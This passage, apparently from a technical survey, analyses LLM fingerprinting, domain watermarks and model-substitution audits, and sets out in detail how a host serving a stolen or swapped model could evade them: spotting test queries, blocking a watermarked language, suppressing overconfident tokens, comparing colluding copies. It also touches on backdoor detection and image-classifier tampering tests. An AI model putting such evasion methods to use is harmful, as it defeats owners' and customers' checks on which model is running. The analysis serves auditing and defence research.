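Nasery, Hayase and colleagues choose such answers with a method called Perinucleus sampling. The owner gives the question to the original model and ranks the possible next tokens by probability. The top tokens, counted until their probabilities add up to at least 80%, form the nucleus. The owner then picks one of the next three tokens at random and trains the model to answer with it. For example, if the model would begin its answer about Germany with "German" 75% of the time and "The" 10% of the time, those two tokens form the nucleus, and "Deutsch" might be one of the three just outside it. Before training, the model gave the chosen answers with an average probability of 1.4%.

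A completely random answer would be more distinctive, but the model has to change more to learn it. When the owner paired ordinary English prompts with random answers, the model's quality dropped significantly after 256 fingerprints. With Perinucleus answers, the owner could embed the 24,576 mentioned earlier. After further training on a standard set of instructions, 77% of 1,024 Perinucleus fingerprints still worked, compared with 9% of those with random answers.

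The disadvantage, as explained earlier, is that an unrelated model might give the same answer. With three candidates, the owner can guarantee only that this happens at most a third of the time. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, apply this guarantee to a test of 1,024 questions. For a false-claim rate of at most one in 1,000, the owner needs

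*m* ≥ 1024/3 + √((1024/2) × ln 1000) ≈ 401 matches.

A host can therefore escape by catching about 61% of the fingerprint questions, or 49% if only 77% of the fingerprints still work. If the host cannot distinguish these questions from genuine ones, it has to flag the same share of its customers' queries.

The guarantee is very cautious. If unrelated models matched 1.4% of the time, as the original did before training, 28 matches would give the same false-claim rate, and the host would have to catch over 97% of the questions. Other companies' models may well say "Deutsch" more often than that, but an owner could measure the rate on a few dozen of those models and use it to set the threshold.

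With the high threshold, a host may not need a detector. Gloaguen and colleagues used a system prompt (a standing instruction that the host adds to every conversation) to ask the model to reason before answering, and this was enough to prevent a claim on two of the three models they tested. They counted only exact matches with the trained reply, so an owner who accepted a looser match might have done better.

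A host may also be able to tell the owner's queries from ordinary requests. In the original method, the owner picks a common English word and asks a language model to "Generate a sentence starting with" that word. One resulting query breaks off after "From the majestic mountains to the serene oceans". People seldom send a chatbot half a sentence like this. A host that knew the method could generate thousands of such openings, train a classifier on them and probably catch many of the owner's queries with few false positives. Questions written by people would be safer for the owner.

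### A watermark that appears only in French

Gloaguen and colleagues combine fingerprinting with watermarking, so they don't need fixed questions. The model watermarks its answers only in a chosen domain, such as French, and the owner can test a suspect service with any French prompts.

At each step, the watermark uses a secret key and the previous token to select a quarter of the vocabulary as "green" tokens. It adds 4 to their scores before the model converts scores into probabilities, which multiplies the odds of picking a green token by *e*⁴, or about 55. The owner would normally have to run this procedure on its own server, but here the model learns to imitate it from French text, while a second training term penalises any token that becomes more likely than before on other text.

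To test a service, the owner joins the answers together and counts green tokens. Leaving out a small correction to the variance, the test statistic for *n* tokens is

*Z* = (share of green tokens − 0.25) / √(0.25 × 0.75/*n*),

and the owner claims the model if *Z* exceeds 3.09, which an unrelated model would do about once in 1,000 tests. If 30% of the tokens in an answer are green, the owner needs about 720 tokens, or four answers of 200 tokens. If only 26% are green, it needs about 18,000 tokens, or 90 answers.

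A fingerprint spread over a whole topic is hard to weaken enough to prevent detection. When the host rewrote every answer with a paraphraser built to remove this kind of watermark, the owner could still detect it after about 50 queries. With 1,000 queries, which cost roughly $0.20 at OpenAI's GPT-5 prices, the test detected the fingerprint after every modification that Gloaguen and colleagues tried, including further training on French conversations.

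### What a language-model judge noticed

Gloaguen and colleagues also tested whether a host could spot the queries. They asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, whether each input might be an attempt to reveal a fingerprint, then asked the same about each reply. The genuine queries were 1,000 prompts from the Alpaca collection, with replies from an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B.

| Fingerprint | Queries | Replies |
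|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | caught | caught |
| Scalable Fingerprinting | all missed | "relatively low" recall |
| French watermark | all missed | "relatively low" recall |

The false-positive rate (FPR) was below 3%.

The Instructional Fingerprinting queries were easy to catch. In this version, each jumbled prompt ends with "A hint: this is a FINGERPRINT message" and the model's reply begins "Based on my fingerprint", so a search for the word "fingerprint" would have worked just as well.

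For Scalable Fingerprinting, Gloaguen and colleagues used 1,024 prompts from Dolly, a public collection of instructions written by people, rather than the half-sentences described above. The judge therefore had to distinguish one collection of ordinary instructions from another, and its failure doesn't show that it would have missed the original method's queries.

The test also measures only one point on the ROC curve. The judge's instructions were to be "very confident" because false positives were highly undesirable, so it behaved like a detector with a very high threshold. Such a detector can miss nearly everything and still be useful at a lower threshold. If its scores for fingerprint and ordinary queries were normally distributed with equal spread, and its AUC were 0.76, it would catch less than 2% of fingerprint queries at an FPR of 0.1%. At an FPR of 24% it would catch 61%, which is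 what a host needs under the rule of 401 matches. Having the judge score each query from 0 to 100 would have given the whole curve for about the same cost.

A host may do better to check replies as well as queries, because unlikely answers and distorted word choice are easier to notice in the replies.

### Blocking French

A host that knows the fingerprint's domain is French can run a language identifier on every query and flag the French ones, without needing a judge. This filter's recall is 100%, and its false positive rate is the share of genuine traffic that is in French.

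If that share is 3%, the ROC curve rises in a straight line from the origin to 100% recall at 3% FPR, and the AUC is 0.985. The total variation distance between fingerprint and genuine queries is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. So queries that looked completely ordinary to the judge are almost perfectly separable from the traffic as a whole, and they escape filtering only because the host doesn't know which feature to look for.

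Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that a host could block the domain, but describe this as "a significant cost for the adversary". By the accuracy figures used earlier, refusing 3% of queries lowers the service's accuracy by 2.7 points, and sending them to a legal model lowers it by less than half a point. The loss of business depends on the host's customers. A company that sells a chatbot in Paris could lose nearly all of its business by refusing French, while one that serves programmers in Texas might hardly notice.

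The fingerprint also lowers the quality of the model's French answers, so the host loses less by rerouting French prompts. Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score answers to French prompts out of 10. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.90 before fingerprinting and 4.82 afterwards, while an unmodified Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, scored 6.47. By this measure, a host would improve its service to French customers by sending them to the smaller model. On a French benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, however, the fingerprinted Llama scored higher than the small Qwen, 63% to 59%. Rerouting 3% of the traffic would still lower overall accuracy by only about a tenth of a point. The owner can use a weaker watermark to protect quality, but then needs more queries to detect it.

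Gloaguen and colleagues tried translating each French prompt into Chinese and back, which left the watermark intact because the model still received French. A host could instead translate the prompt into English and then translate the stolen model's English answer into French. The model would never receive a French prompt, so it should never add the watermark. French customers would get the model's ordinary answers, apart from translation errors and a short delay. A language is therefore a risky choice of domain for a watermark. Translation wouldn't help against a watermark on medicine, because a medical question is still medical in English.

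The host gains little by blocking only some of the French queries. Suppose the stolen model's French answers contain 30% green tokens and the owner collects 50,000 usable tokens. An average green share of 25.6% then reaches the detection threshold. To lower the average that far, the host has to divert about 88% of French queries to an unmarked model, and even then the owner would detect the fingerprint in half of its tests.

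### Guessing the domain

If the host doesn't know which domain the fingerprint covers, each wrong guess annoys customers without catching any fingerprint queries. For example, a host that blocks German and Spanish prompts loses the customers who write in those languages and still misses fingerprint queries in French.

The owner's best choice of domain depends on how the host would guess. Suppose there are ten plausible domains, nine with 1% of the traffic each and one with 30%. If the owner picks among them with equal probability, the host can block the nine small ones, give up 9% of its traffic and escape detection nine times out of ten. If the owner instead picks each domain with probability proportional to its traffic, blocking the same nine works only 23% of the time. If the candidate domains covered all of the traffic, the host could do no better against proportional picking than by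 flagging queries at random.

This is a reason to avoid very narrow domains. A watermark on questions about beekeeping would be hard to guess, but a host that learned of it could block the subject with almost no effect on its service. Blocking a broad domain would disrupt the host's service more, but watermarking one also damages more of the owner's own service. A broad watermark may also be easier to discover, since more of the model's answers carry it. Some subjects, such as mathematics, are poor choices because the next word is often nearly fixed, so a watermark can influence fewer word choices and the owner needs more queries to detect it. A mathematics watermark also lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on school problems from 61% to 56%.

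The host has the weights, however, so it can search for the fingerprinted topic offline instead of guessing and blocking customers. Some prompts can reveal whether a model watermarks its answers. Gloaguen and colleagues argue that these work only if the host knows the domain, but a host could test French, then German, then medicine, and so on through a few hundred subjects. This would take only computing time. An unexplained drop in quality in one language would be another clue, especially if the host can compare the stolen model with a similar one.

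Keeping the domain secret therefore seems to give only weak protection over a long period. An owner who knows what kind of business is likely to steal the model can choose a domain in which that business must keep answering questions, and then secrecy matters much less.

### Queries the host has seen before

A host can easily catch a repeated fingerprint query, even one that reads naturally, if it knows the query was a test. A list of known fingerprint queries catches every exact repeat, and its false positive rate is close to zero because customers rarely type the same sentence word for word. *CTCC* (2025) calls this problem fingerprint leakage. Hosts could share the list once a dispute has exposed some queries.

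The owner can reword a leaked query, but the reworded version may not work. When Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5-mini paraphrase every query, the Scalable Fingerprinting test still succeeded on two models but failed on the third. A host could respond by flagging anything close in meaning to a leaked query, but this would also flag some customers' queries about the same thing.

Using each question only once is safer, and is a large part of the reason for embedding so many. Suppose an owner embeds 8,192 fingerprints and uses 100 per test, which is enough for 81 tests. To keep the false-claim rate to at most one in 1,000, the owner needs 52 matches in a test. If 60% of the fingerprints survive the thief's further training and the host does no filtering, the owner would get those matches about 96% of the time.

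A domain fingerprint never runs out of questions, and the owner loses only the questions that leak. But if the domain itself leaks, the owner loses the whole fingerprint.

*CTCC* tries to avoid both problems by training the model on a rule that spans several messages. The model gives a fixed reply when the user contradicts an earlier message, for example by saying "I don't like drinking water" and later "I drank three bottles of water today", and answers normally when the messages are consistent. If one conversation leaks, the owner can write another with a different contradiction. But a host that worked out the rule could use a language model to flag every conversation in which the user contradicts an earlier statement. This would also wrongly flag customers who change their minds or correct themselves, which people do fairly often in long conversations.

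Prompts from public datasets have a similar weakness, even before any test has taken place. Gloaguen and colleagues took their French prompts from a translated version of Alpaca and their Scalable Fingerprinting questions from Dolly. A host could download these datasets and flag every exact match, again with almost no false positives. An owner who can use any French prompt can write new ones. With Scalable Fingerprinting, private questions have to be written before training, because the owner can't add more to a stolen copy.

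### Hosts that compare their copies

An owner who licenses a model to many companies can put different fingerprints in each copy in order to trace a leaked copy to its source. But dishonest licensees can then detect fingerprint queries by comparing their copies. If three of them run every query through all three copies, an ordinary question should usually get similar answers, while a query for a fingerprint present in only one copy gets a different answer from that copy. The group can refuse any query on which the copies differ. Its false positives are genuine questions that also get different answers, and running three copies triples its running cost.

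To counter hosts who compare answers from several copies of a model, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues give each fingerprint to a random subset of the copies. In their experiment with 2,048 copies and 2,048 fingerprints, each copy had a 24.3% chance of receiving any given fingerprint. Three particular copies would therefore share about 1.4% of the fingerprints (0.243³), or about 29. Comparing answers can't reveal those 29, because all three copies give the same unlikely reply.

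The owner then scores every licensee by how many of the observed matches its copy should have produced. If the group refuses everything except the 29 shared fingerprints, each member scores 29, while an innocent licensee scores about seven on average. Each copy needed about 500 fingerprints for near-perfect identification against groups of three. That number rises steeply with group size, but so does the cost of running all the copies.

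### A detector trained on past queries

A host can also train a classifier on old test queries and hope that it recognises new ones. The small neural network from *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* is one such classifier, and its input is a list of numbers that represents each query's meaning. The host uses the strong model it advertises only for the queries that the network flags.

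The study trained the detector to tell LLMmap queries from ordinary prompts in the UltraChat collection. LLMmap identifies a model by sending it questions such as "Which model is this?" with various prefixes. The study used 640 of LLMmap's 800 queries for training, held out the other 160, and measured success on 100 queries. It also tried the detector against two tests that use UltraChat prompts: LLM-idio, which classifies a model by its writing style, and Model Equality Testing (MET), which compares the distribution of a model's answers with that of the real model.

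The table shows how often each service passed as the strong model.

| Test and model family | Weak model alone | With the query detector | Real strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap, Gemma | 12% | 35% | 92% |
| LLMmap, Qwen2 | 4% | 70% | 81% |
| LLMmap, Phi-3 | 6% | 70% | 91% |
| LLM-idio, Gemma | 7.2% | 7.2% | 98.8% |
| LLM-idio, Qwen2 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 98.6% |
| LLM-idio, Phi-3 | 28.8% | 28.8% | 77.2% |
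| MET, Gemma | 6.7% | 13.3% | 100% |
| MET, Qwen2 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 96.7% |
| MET, Phi-3 | 43.3% | 50.0% | 96.7% |

The detector made a large difference against LLMmap and none against LLM-idio. The small gains against MET were each two extra passes in 30 trials, which could easily be luck.

The detector failed against LLM-idio because it had learned to treat UltraChat prompts as genuine, and LLM-idio consists of UltraChat prompts. A different detector might have found some pattern in them, although there is probably little to find. A host could have caught every one by checking queries against a stored copy of the whole UltraChat collection.

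The LLMmap pass rates don't directly measure the detector's recall, because even the real strong model sometimes fails the test. If every flagged query passed at the strong model's rate and every other query at the weak model's, the recall would be (35 − 12)/(92 − 12) = 29% for Gemma, 86% for Qwen2 and 75% for Phi-3. But the detector's only input is the query, so its recall should be the same whichever models the host uses. And when the host used a small Gemma model to imitate a larger Qwen2, or the reverse, the detector never helped it pass LLMmap, although the real models passed 80% and 97% of the time. Something other than detection must be affecting these rates, so they are only weak evidence of how well a trained detector recognises new queries.

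### Audits that use ordinary prompts

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls this tactic "benchmark evasion". The host stores known test questions, recognises them by exact text or by similarity, and answers only those with the real model. This defeats any audit built on a published benchmark or on asking the model its name.

The rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues takes its prompts from real conversations in WildChat instead of using fixed questions. The auditor sends the service 100 prompts, one call each, and generates 100 answers to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model. To score an answer, the auditor finds each token's position in the trusted model's list of next tokens, ordered from most to least likely, and averages the logarithms of those positions. The rank of the service's answer is the share of trusted answers that score lower, from 0 to 1, with ties broken at random.

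To check whether the ranks spread evenly, the auditor sorts them from smallest to largest, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ]².

With four prompts, ranks of 0.1, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.9 give an ω² of 0.02, which is as small as one could reasonably expect. Ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, which is large enough to reject, at the 5% level, the claim that the models are the same.

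Zhu and colleagues averaged the chance of detection as the share of traffic the provider substitutes ranged from none to all. For models compressed to 4 bits per weight, the average was 39% for Gemma-2-9B, 59% for Mistral-7B and 64% for Llama-3.2-3B. For 8-bit compression, it was 13% for Llama and only 5% for the other two, no better than the test's false alarm rate. A hidden instruction telling the model to ignore its safety training was much easier to detect, with averages above 85%.

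The ordinary prompts protect the auditor only if the host hasn't stored them. WildChat is public, so a careful auditor would use other prompts. A business customer's best source is its own past queries. If the customer mixes new queries of the same kind into its daily work, the host can't tell the test from normal use and has to serve that customer the real model most of the time to pass. Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a host that knows it. They suggest that such a host might route only the prompts likely to produce unusual ranks to the real model.

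An auditor whose prompts look like ordinary requests needs more of them, because each answer contains only a little evidence about the model. A provider can dilute that evidence by using a substitute model for only part of its traffic. Halving the substituted share halves the shift in the ranks, so the auditor needs about four times as many prompts to detect it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that MET could no longer detect an 8-bit version of a large Llama model once the provider used it for only 20% of queries. The provider didn't need to detect the auditor's queries to do this, but it had to answer the other 80% with the model it advertised, which limits how much it could save.

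More revealing prompts let an auditor send fewer queries, but they are easier to recognise. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a service for random digits or coin flips, because each model's supposedly random answers have their own biases. The auditor first runs a small trial on known models to work out how many queries to send. If the substitute model gives enough answers that the real model rarely gives, halving the substituted share only doubles the number of queries needed. On pairs of models that differed clearly enough in the trial, the audit detected substitution of 30% of traffic 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. But the auditor has to repeat the same request many times, and few customers ask a chatbot for a long series of coin flips. A provider that knew the method could send all such requests to the real model at very little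 expense.

Trusted hardware would remove the need for secret queries. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes processors with a sealed area that can certify to the customer which model is running. In a trial with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced throughput by less than 3% and increased the wait for the first word of each answer by about 16%. But the provider has to agree to install the hardware, and a provider that is substituting models has good reason to refuse.

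## Checking the answer as well as the query

A host that can't recognise a fingerprint query can inspect the model's answer instead. Even a query that looks ordinary has to produce an answer that identifies the stolen model, and the host sees that answer before the owner does. This is the most serious objection to the claim that natural-looking queries protect the owner.

Checking the answers can reveal fingerprint queries without breaking the limit on detectors described earlier. That limit applies when fingerprint queries and genuine ones come from the same distribution. One model's answers to them then do too, and reading the answers adds nothing. But a real test uses a fixed list of questions that the owner trained into the model, and a customer will almost never type one of them exactly. A host that reads only the queries can't exploit this, because it doesn't know the list. The stolen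 model reacts differently to the listed questions, and a host that also reads the replies may see the difference.

The rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues has no such list, because nobody trained the model on its prompts. Nasery, Contente and colleagues count it among the methods their attacks don't cover.

### Why a memorised reply comes with unusual confidence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In an ordinary reply, the chosen token's probability is high in the middle of a stock phrase and lower where several continuations are plausible. An answer about a leaking tap could begin with "First", "Turn" or "You", and similar choices arise every few words. Training a model repeatedly on a fixed reply raises the probability of each token in it until the whole sequence is almost certain.

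*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this in backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model so that a secret trigger produces a fixed reply. Trained-in fingerprints work the same way. If 10% of 10,000 training examples contain the trigger and training passes over the data three times, the model sees the fixed reply 3,000 times and each ordinary example three times.

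Their detector flags a reply when the model gave a probability near 1 to every token in a long unbroken run. The table gives its recall and false-positive rate (FPR), averaged over five kinds of trigger.

| Queries | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Deepseek-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat (general conversation) | 99.3% at 5.3% FPR | 98.8% at 6.0% FPR | 99.7% at 3.8% FPR |
| SIQA (questions about social situations) | 99.4% at 1.7% FPR | 99.7% at 1.4% FPR | 99.8% at 9.4% FPR |
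| CommonsenseQA (general knowledge) | 97.0% at 7.8% FPR | 94.1% at 18.6% FPR | 97.7% at 8.7% FPR |

The detector's recall of 99.3% is almost high enough for a host to defeat a one-match rule over eight queries. A query detector with an AUC of 0.95 would have to flag 56% of genuine traffic to reach that level, whereas this one flagged about 5%. It also barely slows responses, which averaged 5.44 seconds with the detector and 5.42 without it in a timing test on Llama.

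These figures probably overstate how well a host can detect fingerprints. In each trial, every trigger led to the same long reply, much as in Instructional Fingerprinting. Many other schemes give each question its own one-word answer, so the model sees each answer far less often in training, and a single word can't form a long run.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the FPR for Qwen on CommonsenseQA is high because Qwen had already trained on those questions or similar ones, and so answered them with great confidence. A model can be confident in a reply because it memorised a fingerprint or because the question is easy, and the probabilities may look the same in both cases.

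### Altering every reply, or only the suspicious ones

A host could skip detection and alter every reply a little. The crudest way, making the model's choice of words more random, works badly. Gloaguen and colleagues could still detect all three fingerprints they compared at every randomness setting they tried, and more extreme settings make the answers noticeably worse.

Blocking the model's most probable words hides fingerprints much better, but it also makes genuine answers worse. Nasery, Contente and colleagues therefore added a confidence check, so that the host blocks words only where the model's confidence is suspiciously high. Most genuine answers then go out unchanged, which restores most of the lost quality.

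They measured the loss in accuracy as a percentage of the model's average accuracy over their four benchmarks without the attack, so a drop from 60% to 57% is a 5% loss. The table shows the results for six trained-in fingerprints and for domain watermarks, which they attacked with a different method.

| Fingerprint | What the owner accepts as a match | Evasion rate | Relative loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
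| Instructional Fingerprinting | A keyword anywhere in the reply | 100% | under 5% |
| Perinucleus answers | The expected word anywhere | 100% | under 5% |
| Chain & Hash | The expected word anywhere | 95% | under 6% |
| Implicit Fingerprints (natural questions, sentence-long replies) | The whole sentence anywhere | 100% | about 5% |
| FPEdit (short phrase pairs, such as "ML CONFERENCE" and "NeurIPS") | The expected phrase anywhere | about 90% | about 10% |
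| EditMF (invented facts about novels) | The right name in reply to any of four wordings | 95% on Qwen, 70% on Llama | very little |
| Domain watermark (medical questions) | A significant watermark in a single answer | 65% | about 8% |

FPEdit resisted evasion better than most fingerprints because it edits selected weights directly, which leaves the model less overconfident about the expected phrase. The host's confidence check therefore misses more fingerprint replies, and the host has to interfere with more of each reply to compensate. The paper's overview lists 100% evasion for FPEdit, but the detailed results support that figure only under strict matching, which requires the reply to open with the phrase.

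All of these trials used chat models with about one to eight billion parameters. The larger ones lost less quality, so the loss might be even smaller for the models most worth stealing. But the trials left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. In those models, one altered word near the start could do more damage.

### The customers who pay

Of the four benchmarks, the trivia questions, which call for short factual answers, lost accuracy fastest as the host interfered with more words. A long explanation, unlike a one-word answer, can start differently and still reach the right conclusion.

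While a query filter mostly catches odd inputs, a confidence check is more likely to wrongly flag the plainest questions, because a good model answers them with near certainty.

### More lenient matching

The owner's simplest response is to accept looser matches. With Instructional Fingerprinting, the mildest form of word-blocking hid 80% of fingerprints from an owner who required the exact opening, but only 38% from one who accepted a keyword anywhere in the answer. The host then had to interfere more heavily, but even then the confidence check kept the loss below 5%.

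Looser matching still helps if the owner has many fingerprints. Nasery, Contente and colleagues put 128 Chain & Hash fingerprints into a model, so about six still work at 95% evasion. If an unrelated model matches on 0.1% of questions, an owner who sends all 128 and requires three matches would catch this host 96% of the time and make a false claim about once in 3,000 tests. But one of the expected words in this trial was "Every", which an unrelated model could easily use by chance. If unrelated models matched on 1% of questions, the owner would need seven matches for a similar false-claim rate and would catch the host only 46% of the time.

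EditMF avoids much of this problem, since an unrelated model is very unlikely to guess the hero of a novel that doesn't exist. An owner who has 16 such facts and requires two matches would catch the host 97% of the time at 70% evasion, but only 19% of the time at the 95% evasion measured on the small Qwen model.

*Towards Secure Model Sharing with Approximate Fingerprints* (Nasery and Oh, 2025) proposes giving up exact strings, both when training the fingerprint and when checking it. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant symbols to a message so that the reader can recover it even if some symbols change or disappear. The owner encrypts a passage with a secret key, sends the result as a query, and checks whether the reply decodes to something similar to the passage. This worked on all 12 models tested, even when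 the host deleted words from the reply, swapped in synonyms or paraphrased it.

Although *iSeal* makes the answer harder to disguise, its queries would be easier to spot because they are encoded strings instead of sentences. Few customers send a chatbot long runs of meaningless characters, so a host could probably refuse all such queries while rejecting very few legitimate ones, as it can with the gibberish that automated searches produce.

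### Less confident fingerprints

An owner could also stop training earlier, so that the expected answer is likely but not certain. However, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues found that further training tends to erase the less confident fingerprints. Suppose a model gives the expected answer a probability of 99.9% and the normal answer 0.1%, odds of about 1,000 to one. If a thief's further training divides those odds by seven, the expected answer still has a probability of 99.3%. If the probability had started at 60%, the same change would reduce it to about 18%, and the model would usually give the normal answer.

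The owner therefore has to trade protection against a host who reads probabilities for protection against one who retrains the model. Nasery, Contente and colleagues conclude that no adjustment to the training can avoid this trade-off. Their evidence comes from ordinary training, so the conclusion may not hold for fingerprints made by editing weights. An owner could also embed thousands of weak fingerprints and rely on enough of them surviving, but these need a larger test.

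### Signals spread through a long answer

Domain watermarks hold up best, and the 65% evasion rate understates their strength because it counts single answers, while the owner's test combines many. Before the attack, the median answer had a p-value (the chance of so strong a watermark in unmarked text) of about 10⁻¹¹, or a *Z* of 6.7. Afterwards it was about 0.05, or a *Z* of 1.64. Since *Z* grows with the square root of the amount of text, four typical answers together would give 3.3, which exceeds the threshold of 3.09 used earlier, so the owner would need four queries instead of one.

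To have even an equal chance of passing a test of 1,000 answers, the host would have to bring the average *Z* of each answer down to about 0.1, which means removing 98.5% of the signal. The measured attack removed about three-quarters of it and already lowered quality by 8%. (The caption to the paper's graph makes that 10%.)

The attack was possible because the watermark leaked out of its domain. About 35% of the texts the model wrote from unrelated openings carried a significant watermark, and the host could estimate which words the watermark favoured by comparing the model with another one. Gloaguen and colleagues report that their fingerprint shows up only within its domain, so the leak may depend on how carefully the owner trains the model. When they forced the model to answer French questions in English, the watermark became weaker, but 1,000 queries still revealed it on all three models.

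A host with several good models can also compare their answers. In *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), comparing three models' answers hid between 78% and 100% of fingerprints on average, with little or no loss of accuracy.

### From refused queries to slightly worse answers

For memorised fingerprints, the false-positive argument is much weaker if the host checks the answer as well. The host still wrongly flags some genuine customers, but they get a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal, and many won't notice.

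In the earlier example, the stolen model was right 90% of the time and the best legal model 75%, giving the host a 15-point lead. A 5% relative loss reduces that lead by 4.5 points, to 10.5. Against FPEdit, the host would lose 9 points and keep 6. Rerouting queries to beat a one-match rule reduced the lead by a little over 8 points.

The loss of accuracy can still deter a thief when the legal alternative is nearly as good. If the best legal model were right 86% of the time, the host would gain only 4 percentage points by stealing, less than the 4.5 it would lose by hiding the theft.

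## Tampering tests: why sensitive queries are easier to detect, and why rerouting makes false positives cheap

In a tampering test, the owner of a model hosted by a cloud provider checks whether the model's answers have changed. For an image classifier, the evidence is a test image that gets a different label than the original model gave it.

Ordinary images are inefficient for detecting tampering because most alterations leave most labels unchanged. *VerIDeep* cites a compression method that shrank the image classifier VGG-16 to a forty-ninth of its size and lowered its accuracy by only 0.33%. A backdoor can be even harder to notice. In another of the paper's examples, a tampered face-recognition model identifies people correctly unless they wear a particular pair of glasses, and then it always gives the same wrong name.

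Hoque and colleagues altered classifiers in six ways, including pruning (deleting the smallest weights), quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits) and planting a backdoor. The altered classifiers gave a genuine image a different label 7.1% of the time on average. At that rate, an owner needs 41 images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. When they retrained only the last layer, the rate was 0.24%, and an owner would need about 1,250 images.

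### Images close to a decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary separates the inputs that get one label from those that get another. Altering the model moves the boundary a little, and images close to it end up on the other side. Hoque and colleagues tested five published methods of making such images:

- IBSF, from Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, adjusts the pixels of a genuine image until the model finds several labels almost equally likely.
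- SDBF, from Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SDBF*, looks for places where the boundary is also steep, so that a small change to the model makes a large difference to its output.
- SSF is the method introduced in *VerIDeep*. It adjusts the pixels so that the model's output reacts as strongly as possible to small changes in the weights.
- PublicCheck, from Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022), in *PublicCheck*, uses a generative network to turn an image into a compact code. It nudges the code and turns it back into an image, repeating this until the label changes.
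- MiSentry builds a collection of altered models and adjusts the pixels until these disagree with the original. It also keeps the original model's uncertainty about the image within a normal range.

Sensitive images let the owner detect tampering with many fewer queries. With IBSF, one image detected a subtle attack on a ten-label classifier 35.7% of the time when the image sat between two labels, and 65.2% when it sat between all ten. The IBSF paper also offers a proof that sensitivity grows with the number of labels, but the experiments are better evidence. The proof defines sensitivity as the cross-entropy between the model's outputs before and after tampering, which is log *K* for *K* equally likely labels. The formula also gives log *K* for an unaltered model, so it measures the model's uncertainty rather than how much tampering changes its output.

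### The sensitivity gap as a lower bound

The owner chose the test images because the model treats them unusually, and the provider can run the model to look for that behavior. *VerIDeep* argues that a provider can't distinguish its test images from common inputs, and the IBSF paper calls its images "almost indistinguishable" from their sources, but these claims are roughly true only of how the images look to a person.

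Hoque and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Take a collection *T* of possible altered models. An input's sensitivity is the probability that its label changes under an alteration drawn at random from *T*. The gap Δ is the average sensitivity of fingerprint queries minus the average sensitivity of genuine ones. The theorem relates Δ to the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of query and to the balanced accuracy of the best possible detector:

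TV ≥ |Δ| and best balanced accuracy ≥ (1 + |Δ|)/2.

The proof is short.

1. Pick one altered model and collect every input that it labels differently from the original. Call this set *A*.
2. The probability that a fingerprint query falls in *A* is the rate at which fingerprint queries change label under this alteration. The same goes for genuine queries.
3. TV is the largest difference between the two probabilities over all possible sets, so the difference for *A* can't exceed it.
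4. This is true of every altered model in *T*, so it is also true of the average over *T*. That average difference is Δ.
5. The best detector's recall minus its false-positive rate (FPR) equals TV, and balanced accuracy is half of one plus that difference. It is therefore at least (1 + Δ)/2.

If Δ is negative, the host can flag the queries whose labels stay the same, and the argument goes through with |Δ|.

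For example, IBSF's images changed label 45.76% of the time and genuine images 7.09%, a gap of 38.7 percentage points. Suppose a host picks an altered model at random for each query and flags the query if that model disagrees with the original. On average, the host catches 45.76% of the fingerprint queries and clears 92.91% of the genuine ones, so its balanced accuracy, the mean of the two, is 69.3%.

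That detector is mediocre, since it misses more than half of the fingerprint queries. But it uses only whether two labels agree, and the theorem gives only a lower bound on how well the host can do.

The same reasoning weakens the evidence that a host can't filter PublicCheck's queries. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise their test images, and it did no better than guessing. When they instead flagged images that an autoencoder rebuilt badly, they had to flag about half of the genuine images to catch 90% of the test images. They concluded that a provider would have to give up on filtering. But in another trial, two PublicCheck images exposed a compressed classifier 98% of the time, while two random training images did so less than 10% of the time. A host with both the original and compressed models could have flagged every pair of images on which the models disagreed, catching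 98% of the test pairs at an FPR below 10%.

### Five methods against a trained detector

Running several altered models on every query would take a lot of computation, so Hoque and colleagues trained classifiers on measurements from a single run of one model. The measurements include how confident the model is, how close the scores of its top labels are, and how far the image's internal representation is from those of genuine images. For PublicCheck, they added statistics on texture and colour. Each classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees. They trained one for each fingerprinting method and tested it on fingerprint images from separate runs of that method.

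The experiments paired each of three classifier designs (ResNet-50, MobileNetV3 and ViT-B/16) with each of three datasets (CIFAR-100, the traffic signs of GTSRB, and ImageNet). Each of the nine pairings had 30 altered models and 500 fingerprint images per method. The table gives averages over all nine.

| Method | Fingerprint labels that changed | Gap | Balanced accuracy the gap guarantees | Recall | FPR | Measured balanced accuracy |
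|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 49.4% | 0.423 | 71.1% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| IBSF | 45.8% | 0.387 | 69.3% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 0.223 | 61.1% | 98.1% | 1.0% | 98.6% |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 0.137 | 56.9% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 95.6% |
| SSF | 13.0% | 0.059 | 52.9% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

IBSF fails because its queries are designed to make a classifier spread its probability across many labels. Few customers' photos would do that, since a classifier usually gives one label a fairly high probability when the photograph is clear. PublicCheck's weakness is different, in that its generative network leaves visible marks on the images. The IBSF paper points to an image in which the area around a wolf's eye is distorted.

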